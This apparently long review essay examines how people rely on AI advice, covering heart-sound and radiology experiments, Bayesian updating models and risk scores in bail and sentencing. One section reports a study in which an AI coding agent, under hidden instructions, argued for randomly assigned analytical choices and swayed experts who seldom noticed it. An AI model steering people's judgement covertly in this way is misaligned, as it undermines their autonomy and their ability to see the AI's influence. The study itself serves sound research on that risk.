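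The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, nine of the ten suggestions were right, so participants would have scored 90% by following all of them. Their lower score means they under-relied on the system, rejecting between 10% and 21% of the right suggestions, depending on how many participants followed the wrong one. In the last block, every suggestion was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each error meant agreeing with the system. Participants therefore over-relied on it, following 42% of its suggestions.

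Some of those agreements would have happened without advice. But half of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the suggestion, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the session. In the last three blocks, answers given with the system's help were more accurate than the system's own but less accurate than the first answers.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

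It was reasonable for participants to side with the system at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the system is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds that the system is the one in the right are

(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

or about 86%. But this doctor should expect to disagree with such a system on only two recordings in ten. When the system is always wrong, they will disagree on eight in ten, and a result that extreme would come up by chance about once in 5,500 blocks if the system were still working. The participants could have detected the fault by counting disagreements, even though nobody told them which answers were correct.

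Many seem to have doubted themselves instead. Participants in the group that answered first became less confident in their unassisted answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% gave the system too much authority.

A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline would be harder to spot. However, doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, and other signs of illness would make a wrong suggestion easier to reject. The experiment is therefore better evidence that doctors can miss a fault than of how often they would. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor the system statistically, because they see many more cases than any one doctor.

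### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking people to answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, partly because of an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI system's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

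In the heart-sound experiment, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion did not help. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. By itself, this 13-point difference is weak evidence that making people answer first does harm, because with 24 people in each group its standard error is about 7 points.

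The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Buçinca and colleagues tested three techniques and Schlicker and colleagues tested only one of them. The meal planners were also members of the public, and none had heard that the system was 96% accurate at a medical task. To someone who believes such a figure, each disagreement with the system looks like their own error, and writing down an answer first may just make the disagreements more visible.

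Forcing may also be unpopular in daily work. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Staff at a clinic that introduced such a design might click through the first step without thinking about it.

In the German screening programme's safety net, the radiologist also judges first. This order can keep radiologists in practice at reading without help, and it records their initial judgement. But given the heart-sound experiment, a hospital should not assume that this order also protects radiologists from false alerts.

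### Research choices with no correct answer

Many professional decisions have no correct answer to check advice against. Herdağdelen and colleagues, who worked at or with Anthropic, studied such decisions by assigning the advice at random. If people choose an option more often when the AI system is randomly assigned to favour it, the system must have influenced them, whichever option is better.

They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, analysing whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they faced:

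- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs
- whether to adjust for farms' initial levels or compare their changes over time
- whether to cover all members or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count each equally
- whether to recommend expanding the programme or ending it.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would argue for. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions also required it to stay honest, not distort the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

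On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent supported 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When participants had already chosen an option and the agent argued against it, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent in this experiment was instructed to persuade, so 86% is not an estimate of its influence in ordinary use. But agents are not neutral in ordinary use either. When the agent was assigned no side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten research teams let it make these choices, they could all reach the same result and seem to have confirmed it independently.

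The agent's support had a much weaker effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent supported it, but chance could plausibly explain the difference (p = 0.069). The experiment was also less able to detect an effect on recommendations because it included only 50 of them, compared with 200 analytical choices.

Even so, the agent may have influenced the recommendations indirectly. An analyst who has agreed to measure the programme in a way that makes it look wasteful will find it hard to recommend expanding it. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation could therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

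Not all of this counts as automation bias, because both options were defensible and the participants had no evidence that the agent's choice was worse. They knew the statistical methods but were new to the farming problem, and on 39% of the choices they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone without a preference loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The 60% who switched sides are harder to explain this way, though some may have switched because they heard a good argument.

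When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have been aware of its influence, since analysts normally justify a method by its merits, not by who suggested it. However, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) states that choices of this kind depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. An AI system that tried to learn an analyst's values from these choices would therefore mostly learn the results of coin flips.

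### When people give advice too little weight

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can lead to this reluctance. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a person for forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model's past forecasts were less willing to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

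The heart-sound participants saw far worse advice, but their trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. This may be because the forecasters learned the true outcomes and could see every error the model made, whereas a doctor who disagreed with the AI system could not tell who was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked the forecasters to decide in general whether to use the model, and someone who would decline an algorithm in general may still follow its answer once it is on the screen.

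People can also underweight AI advice without disliking algorithms. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants responded too little to AI predictions, as radiologists did in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and others. The participants did so mainly because they were overconfident about their own evidence. They also put in less effort when the AI system made a confident prediction. People who give the system too little weight may therefore still not be checking the case carefully themselves.

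*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of medical diagnosis in which physicians who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could consult it missed out on much of its accuracy. They may have rejected its answers or not asked it the right questions, and the scores alone don't show which.

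### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI system

Most of these experiments did not test the same advice under a human name, so it is unclear whether people responded to the advice itself or to its being from an AI system. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated these two effects in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Every teacher saw a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and 5 was too lenient.

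When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it came from the AI grader. Their own marks were 1.59 points away from the fair one on average, compared with 1.39 points if the harsh mark came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether it was labelled as the AI grader's or a colleague's. Algorithm aversion would have led teachers to correct the AI grader's marks more, and neither result shows this.

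Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the error by 22%, or 0.30 points, in the harsh case. That figure comes from a regression, while the simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. A gap that large between the two estimates is surprising in a randomised experiment, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

Both figures are small compared with the effect of seeing any mark at all. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would be 3 points from the fair one. On average, teachers kept 46% of this error when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from the AI grader. Most of what looks like deference to AI in this experiment would therefore have happened without any mention of AI. Some teachers may also have thought the one wrong answer deserved a larger deduction.

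Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI grader as able and responsible. This is hard to accept because, in their own data, teachers on average rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one in both the harsh and lenient cases. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

### Does the combination beat the person or the system alone?

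*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with an AI system did better than people alone, but an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were more accurate than the system and to lower it when the system was more accurate. Combinations also did worse in decision-making tasks than in tasks that involved creating something.

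The first block of the heart-sound experiment fits this pattern, since the system alone would have scored 90% and participants using it scored 81%. The systems in the meta-analysis are now several years old. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, so the average loss from adding a person could grow unless people get better at recognising which advice to reject.

Sánchez's review is more recent, with searches up to August 2026, but it does not replace the meta-analysis because a single author chose the studies and did not pool their results. It reaches a more favourable conclusion about detection tasks. In one randomised trial, software that pointed out possible polyps during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez found no such benefit for open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence comes only from the GPT-4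 trial, and considers the evidence of harm from reliance on AI preliminary.

The two reviews mostly address different questions. The colonoscopy trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, and combinations of people and AI also did well by that standard in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues' negative result comes from comparing the combination with the better of the person and the system alone, which isn't possible for colonoscopy because no software can yet do one without the doctor. Polyp detection may also suit joint work because a doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at it, whereas checking an unexpected diagnosis from a language model requires reasoning through the whole case again.

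### Which effects recur

The most consistent finding is that people's answers end up too close to one they have already seen. Psychologists call this anchoring and have formal models of it. It occurs when people assess brain scans and when they mark school work. It also occurs when the mark they have seen comes from a colleague, so a human model should not treat it as a special response to AI. Anchoring probably affected the research experiment, because the agent stated its view before the participant had taken one on 77% of the choices.

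People also often fail to notice how the advice affects them. Few doctors noticed that the heart-sound system had failed, and few analysts mentioned the agent. So a hospital will learn little by asking its staff whether they rely on AI too much. It would learn more by comparing their decisions on some cases with the advice and similar cases without it.

Experience protects people from wrong AI advice in some tasks but not in others. Very experienced readers completely resisted false marks on brain scans and partly resisted wrong ratings on mammograms. In the heart-sound experiment, neither work experience nor self-rated skill made a difference, although only 11 participants were experienced physicians. Younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred most to the AI grader. Sánchez also describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's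 wrong advice. Knowing the subject well enough to have strong evidence of one's own may help more than knowing about AI. That would fit these results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

The effects of the AI label and of answering first depend much more on the task and the study design than anchoring does. An AI system could reasonably start by assuming that a new partner will anchor on its advice. It would have no good reason to assume that the partner will trust it more than they would trust a colleague, or that asking for their answer first will make them more independent.

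The experimenters also used far more wrong advice than a working system would give. About a quarter of the mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half of the heart-sound suggestions. In a clinic where only one suggestion in 50 is wrong, staff would have more reason to trust the system and less practice at catching its errors. They might then follow a larger share of its wrong advice than people do in the laboratory, but still make fewer errors overall.

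## Modelling how a person combines AI advice with their own judgement

The experiments show that people move towards an AI system's advice, but not how far a particular person will move on the next case. A model of the person needs a rule for how their belief changes to predict this. Most rules start from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct belief, and represent biases as departures from it.

### Weights on evidence

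Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A 20% chance of cancer is odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up when there is cancer than when there is not. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratios gives the new odds, as long as the pieces of evidence are independent given the true diagnosis. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give each factor a weight by raising it to a power:

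new odds = (prior odds)^γ × (likelihood ratio of own evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio of AI output)^β

A person whose weights are all 1 follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 4, the radiologist's own reading has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an alert has a likelihood ratio of 4. The new odds should be 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A radiologist who gives the alert a weight of 0.5 multiplies by 2 instead of 4 and ends up at 50%, which is neglect. One who gives it a weight of 1.5 multiplies by 8 and ends up at 80%, which is over-reliance. The formula also covers Tversky and Kahneman's participants, who ignored how many engineers were in the group and so gave the prior odds a weight close to zero.

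The weights describe behaviour without explaining it. A radiologist who gives this alert a weight of 0.5 acts exactly like one who gives it full weight but believes its likelihood ratio is only 2.

### Anchoring and time to think

Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI system's output as a β above 1, with relatively less weight on everything else. But a fixed β leaves out the order of events. If the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the alert, the anchor is their own first estimate, and α should be the larger weight. Suppose whatever comes first gets a weight of 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. With the numbers above, the radiologist's final estimate is 74% if the alert comes first and 59% if their own reading does, although the evidence is the same.

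One theory of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early because adjustment takes effort. If so, more time should help them adjust further. To test this, Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI system's prediction. They told participants that the system was 85% accurate. On eight of the 36 test questions, the researchers reversed the system's correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

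This fits the theory, but more time also lets people read more of the ten facts. In the formula, α may have risen while β stayed the same, and the rate of disagreement doesn't show which of them changed. Someone with time to read only three facts has good reason to follow a system they believe is 85% accurate.

Time is limited in most workplaces, so Rastogi and colleagues next asked how to divide it among decisions. They prove that the most uncertain AI predictions should get as much time as possible, provided that extra time raises accuracy on those cases but not on the others. They tested this with 479 participants. The AI system used seven facts about each student, and participants saw those seven and three more. One group got 25 seconds when the system's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Another group got the same times and also saw whether confidence was "low" or "high".

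| Group | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the AI system was wrong and its confidence was low |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time at low confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time at low confidence, confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

No group with AI did better overall than the people without it. Moving time to the uncertain cases made almost no difference by itself, but also showing the confidence label added about six points on cases where the system was both wrong and unsure. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced the whole gain, and a clinic could show it without slowing anyone down.

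The group that got more time on uncertain cases but no label also agreed less often with the system's confident predictions (84%, compared with 88% in the groups whose time did not depend on confidence). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants came to distrust the system because its weakest predictions were the only ones they had long to examine. The proof leaves out this kind of learning from one case to the next.

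### Counting the same test twice

In that experiment, the participant's screen showed every fact the AI system used, so the system's prediction was not independent evidence. The formula treats it as independent, even when all the weights are 1.

Suppose the prior odds of a disease are 1 to 4. A doctor reads a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. An AI system then reads the same test and also reports a likelihood ratio of 4. The report adds no new evidence, so the correct probability is still 50%. If the doctor treats it as a second piece of evidence, they multiply by 4 again and get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

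This error, called correlation neglect, is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source, which counts the shared part twice. The doctor can't correct it by giving AI advice a fixed weight. The right weight here is zero, but if the system had read a second, independent test, the right weight would be 1 and the right answer 80%. The doctor has to know what the advice is based on as well as how accurate it is.

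### Information overlap

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when double counting outweighs the good that the AI system's information does. Their starting point is an identity:

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI system's information − behavioural penalty

The benefit is the fall in the person's expected loss, for example the average squared error of their estimates. The marginal value is how much the loss would fall if the person combined the AI output perfectly with what they already know. The penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and the one that perfect combination would give. In the shared-test example, the marginal value is zero and the penalty is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 whenever the test is positive, so assistance can only do harm.

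The marginal value of an AI system's advice can be very different from the system's accuracy alone, so a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much the system will help. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, where the doctor and the AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, but two independent flags raise it to 83%. In contrast, a highly accurate system that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing.

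To measure how much the two sources share, Amin and colleagues divide the information about a case into many small cues of equal value. The overlap λ is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. If the system uses ten cues and the radiologist has seen seven of them, λ is 0.7. Precision, written τ, is the inverse of the variance of an estimate's error, and it grows with the number of cues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's cues and τ_A that of the AI system's. The expected losses are then

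person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI system alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with AI who neglects the overlap: 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Comparing these losses gives two thresholds. The person does better with the AI system than without it once τ_A is greater than

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If λ is below ½, this is negative, so even a very weak system helps. The AI system alone does better than the person using it once τ_A is greater than

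τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] ÷ 4λ

The combination is the best of the three between these thresholds. That range disappears when the overlap λ reaches ½ + τ_H ÷ [2(τ₀ + τ_H)]. In the table, τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, so this happens at λ = 0.75.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (low) | never | τ_A below 2.19 | τ_A above 2.19 |
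| 0.6 (medium) | τ_A below 0.40 | τ_A from 0.40 to 1.21 | τ_A above 1.21 |
| 0.85 (high) | τ_A below 1 | never | τ_A above 1 |

A weak but informative system can make decisions worse when people neglect the overlap between its cues and their own. They are free to ignore its advice, but they don't know what to ignore. If a shared cue is misleading, such as a harmless shadow that looks like a tumour, they take the system's agreement as confirmation and count the error twice. A weak system with high overlap supplies too few new cues to make up for this.

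By the model's formulas, assistance never raises the loss of a person with this bias by more than 12.5%, even when the overlap is complete. At an overlap of 0.6, the increase stays below 1%. For a clinic deciding whether to introduce a weak system, the money and time it takes may matter more than this added loss.

### How 227 radiologists updated their beliefs

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured double counting among 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray by itself, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, used only the image, so the history was private information. For each finding, participants used a slider to estimate its probability and decided whether to recommend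 treatment or follow-up.

To estimate an updating rule, researchers need the same radiologist's beliefs about the same case with and without AI. Most participants (159) read each of 60 cases only once, which avoids memory effects but doesn't allow this comparison. Another 33 read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

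The main analysis covered two findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the participants by this standard, but more accurate than only 43% when each participant was judged against the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the history.

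After the radiologists saw CheXpert's predictions, their probability estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when CheXpert predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and worsened when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range, and these effects offset each other in the average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

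Agarwal and colleagues then estimated this rule:

log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of AI output + d × log odds without AI

They found b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They call a b smaller than d "automation neglect" and a b larger than d "automation bias", a narrower use of the latter term than in the experiments on wrong advice. A version of the rule in which radiologists treat the AI output as independent of their own reading fitted much better than versions in which they allow for what the two share.

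The doctor with the shared test puts the probability at 50% before seeing the AI report. With b = 0.26, a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by only 1.43, which raises the probability to 59%. That is too high if the AI system read the same test and much too low if it read a different one. The same radiologist can therefore give AI output too much weight in some cases and too little in others.

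Neglect alone could not explain why AI made some assessments worse. People who correctly identified the new information but gave it too little weight would adjust their assessments in the right direction, but not far enough. Any resulting change in their decisions would be an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for d = 1, which is close to the value they estimate.

Double counting can move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Only about 15% of the cases were positive for a given finding, so a prediction of 30% looks like evidence that the finding is present. But if a radiologist already strongly suspects the finding from the same image, a prediction that low may be a reason to lower their estimate. When CheXpert's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas ideal use of the information would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings,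 the AI prediction supported a change in one direction when taken alone, but in the opposite direction when combined with the radiologist's own view. Seeing the prediction increased the average error in those readings by 0.042, compared with a typical error of 0.22.

The exact weights are less certain than the double counting. After adjusting the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often the findings were present, Agarwal and colleagues estimated b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. The independent version of the rule still fitted best, but the two weights were almost equal. The conclusion that radiologists favour their own judgement over the AI's therefore depends heavily on taking the slider settings literally.

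People also differ widely from the average, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists gained more if they had a realistic idea of their own accuracy.

### Withholding advice as an option

Standard deferral methods assign each case to either the person or the AI system. Agarwal and colleagues also choose whether the person sees the AI output. They value a radiologist's time at $10 per case and estimate, from the radiologists' own follow-up decisions, that a false alarm is typically half as bad as a miss. With these two values fixed, the best division of work depends on how much a miss costs.

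For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI system should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without AI. The system would decide the cases where it is confident and hide its output on many uncertain ones, where showing it does harm. If radiologists combined the AI's output with their own judgement perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI.

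This plan has two practical problems. Radiologists who know the rule could infer from a missing prediction that the AI system was uncertain, and might read the case differently. The analysis also treats one finding at a time. If the system is confident about the lungs but not about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray, so automating the lung finding saves less than $10.

### Does automation eventually win?

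In the model of Amin and colleagues, an AI system that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a person who neglects overlap. They call this outcome unavoidable if people's use of AI stays the same, so the conclusion depends on people not learning. It never happens with a person who combines the information perfectly, because that person can always add something or at least do no harm, and the model counts their time as free.

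Whether the AI system ever does better alone also depends on how much information it can get. In the low-overlap example, it has to reach a precision of 2.19 before it does better alone. If all the records it could access would give it a precision of only 2, it would never reach that point, however good its software became. Amin and colleagues treat overlap as roughly constant while a system draws more cues at random from the same pool, but acknowledge that new kinds of data can change it. For example, if a system began to read clinical notes as well as X-rays, some of the radiologist's information would no longer be private.

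Evidence on learning is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable change in how much AI helped the radiologists who completed four sessions. In contrast, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as they began using AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The share of AI-flagged clots they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

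The radiologists learned something, but the agreement rate can't show whether they had found the flags reliable or had stopped checking them. A radiologist who accepts every flag and adds nothing does exactly as well as the AI system alone, but costs more. To show that people had learned to allow for overlap, a study would have to find that they rejected more of the wrong flags and accepted more of the right ones.

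People could learn this without understanding overlap. They would only need to remember how cases turned out at each combination of their own confidence and the AI system's, such as when they were fairly sure and the system was 70% sure. This is difficult because four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence make 52 combinations to learn separately.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that the task is easier when human and AI confidence are perfectly aligned, meaning that an outcome never becomes less likely as either the person or the AI system becomes more confident of it. The best rule is then a single cut-off on AI confidence for each level of human confidence, so the person has to learn four cut-offs instead of 52 separate answers. For example, a doctor who is fairly sure of a disease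 might act whenever the system's confidence exceeds 40%, while a doubtful doctor might act only when it exceeds 80%.

They measure learning by regret, the total value lost compared with always using the best rule. Without alignment, the worst-case regret over T decisions grows at least as fast as √(|H| × |B| × T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. They prove that with perfect alignment, a simple algorithm's regret grows no faster than √(|H| × T × log T). This bound doesn't depend on |B|, so the system can report its confidence in arbitrarily fine steps without making the rule harder to learn.

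Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on recorded decisions from a card game with 703 participants and from four other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. Alignment was imperfect in all five, but algorithms that looked for cut-offs still learned faster than one that treated every combination separately. The exception was guessing people's income from census data, where the outcome did not reliably become more likely as AI confidence rose.

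The learners in these tests were algorithms, and people may track past cases less carefully. The proof also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, whatever they decided. Card players get this feedback, but radiologists in screening often wait years for it. The assumption that people do not learn may therefore be closer to the truth for these radiologists than for most users of AI.

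## Private values and what decisions reveal about them

An AI system may fail to predict what its human partner will do even if it has exact information about the partner's beliefs, because it can't observe the partner's values. Economists who study judges and doctors have worked out when recorded decisions show that someone misjudged a risk, and when they could instead reflect that person's values.

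### The decision threshold

The rule for recalling women after screening also works for other decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. If treating a healthy patient (a false alarm) has cost c_FA and sending a sick one home (a miss) has cost c_miss, the doctor should treat when the risk of disease is above the decision threshold:

p* = c_FA ÷ (c_FA + c_miss)

A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm has a treatment threshold of 10%, and a colleague who considers it four times as bad has a threshold of 20%. Both put the same patient's risk at 15%. Measured in false alarms, treating the patient has an expected harm of 0.85 for both doctors. Not treating has an expected harm of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 for the first doctor, who therefore treats, and 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 for the second, who sends the patient home.

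An observer who assumes that everyone's threshold is 10% will call the choice of the doctor with the 20% threshold an error, and may conclude that this doctor thought the risk was below 10%. An AI system that drew this conclusion might repeat its warning more forcefully, which would achieve nothing because the doctor already believes the warning.

Even when software predicts the risk of reoffending, someone has to choose the threshold for "high risk". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, calls this choice normative rather than empirical. Statistics can show that 35% of similar defendants reoffend, but not whether 35% should count as "high risk" or whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. A judge who rejects a "high risk" label may therefore still agree with the predicted probability.

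### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. This decision seems well suited to comparing people with algorithms, because it depends on a prediction and courts have records of millions of such decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for New York City and described two obstacles. One is that the records show what defendants did only if a judge released them. The other, omitted payoffs, is that the judge may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

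Suppose two defendants each have a 20% chance of failing to appear in court, but one has a 1% chance of committing a violent crime before trial and the other has a 10% chance. If a judge releases the first and detains the second, the decisions look inconsistent when compared with the predictions of an algorithm that predicts only missed court dates. The same happens if the judge releases one of them because she has small children at home.

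The law on what judges should consider differs between places. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that some jurisdictions tell judges to weigh both missed court dates and new crimes, whereas New York's rules mention only missed court dates. A New York judge who detains people for fear of violence may be going beyond the law, but that doesn't mean the judge predicts badly.

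Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the score and a recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd. In the 1,891 cases analysed so far, the judge released 74.4% of defendants without asking for money when the score was available and 74.8% when it was not. Imai and colleagues also found that the recommendations may be too severe unless one gives enough weight to preventing a new crime, relative to avoiding an unnecessarily harsh decision. Under some reasonable weightings, a judge would be right to ignore the harsher recommendations.

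### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

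Part of the explanation is that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so a judge who is lenient because of it gives up much of the score's potential benefit. An article in The Washington Informer reports that this leniency probably came from a long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for a milder sentence, not from an error in prediction.

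I find that reading convincing, mainly because the judges had the risk scores. If they had been lenient only because they didn't know that young people reoffend more, seeing the scores should have made them less lenient. But a judge who distrusted the scores could have behaved the same way, and we can't rule this out from the sentences alone. Asking judges to estimate each defendant's risk before sentencing would help, because a judge who gives a high estimate and then a short sentence is acting on values.

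The leniency also doesn't fully explain the disappointing results. Stevenson and Doleac point out that even under the best conditions, risk predictions explain only a tiny part of the variation in who reoffends.

### When records can show a mistake

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test of whether any combination of values and private information could make a judge's decisions sensible. In the underlying model, the judge estimates each defendant's risk from recorded facts, such as age and criminal record, and from whatever they notice in the courtroom. They then detain everyone whose estimated risk is above their threshold. If no version of this model fits the decisions, the judge has made what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

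Without further restrictions, almost any record of decisions passes the test. Suppose a judge releases many people who have missed court dates before and detains many who never have. The judge may think it is worse to detain people with a history of missed dates, and so apply a higher threshold for detaining them. Or everyone the judge detained may have announced in court that they were about to flee. Behaviour alone cannot in general separate values from errors, so the test has to rule out some of these explanations by assumption.

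The restriction on preferences is that the researcher has to name some recorded facts that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how bad the judge considers each kind of error. For example, a past missed court date matters only as a sign that the defendant may miss another, whereas a defendant's age may not qualify because a judge may be more lenient towards the young. The restriction on information is that the data have to limit how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear if released, because this also limits what the judge could have known about them.

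In New York, a rota assigns judges to shifts, so judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants. Comparing these judges gives the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most lenient judges detain 5% of defendants with clean records, and another 12% are released and fail to appear. If everyone were released, at most 17% of the group would fail to appear, counting all of the detained 5%. A stricter judge detains 30% of similar defendants, and 8% are released and fail to appear. The defendants this judge detained who would have failed to appear are therefore at most 9% of the group (17 − 8), or 30% of those detained (9 ÷ 30).

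The test compares this limit with the judge's other decisions. Among defendants towards whom the judge's values are the same, the following must hold:

highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group

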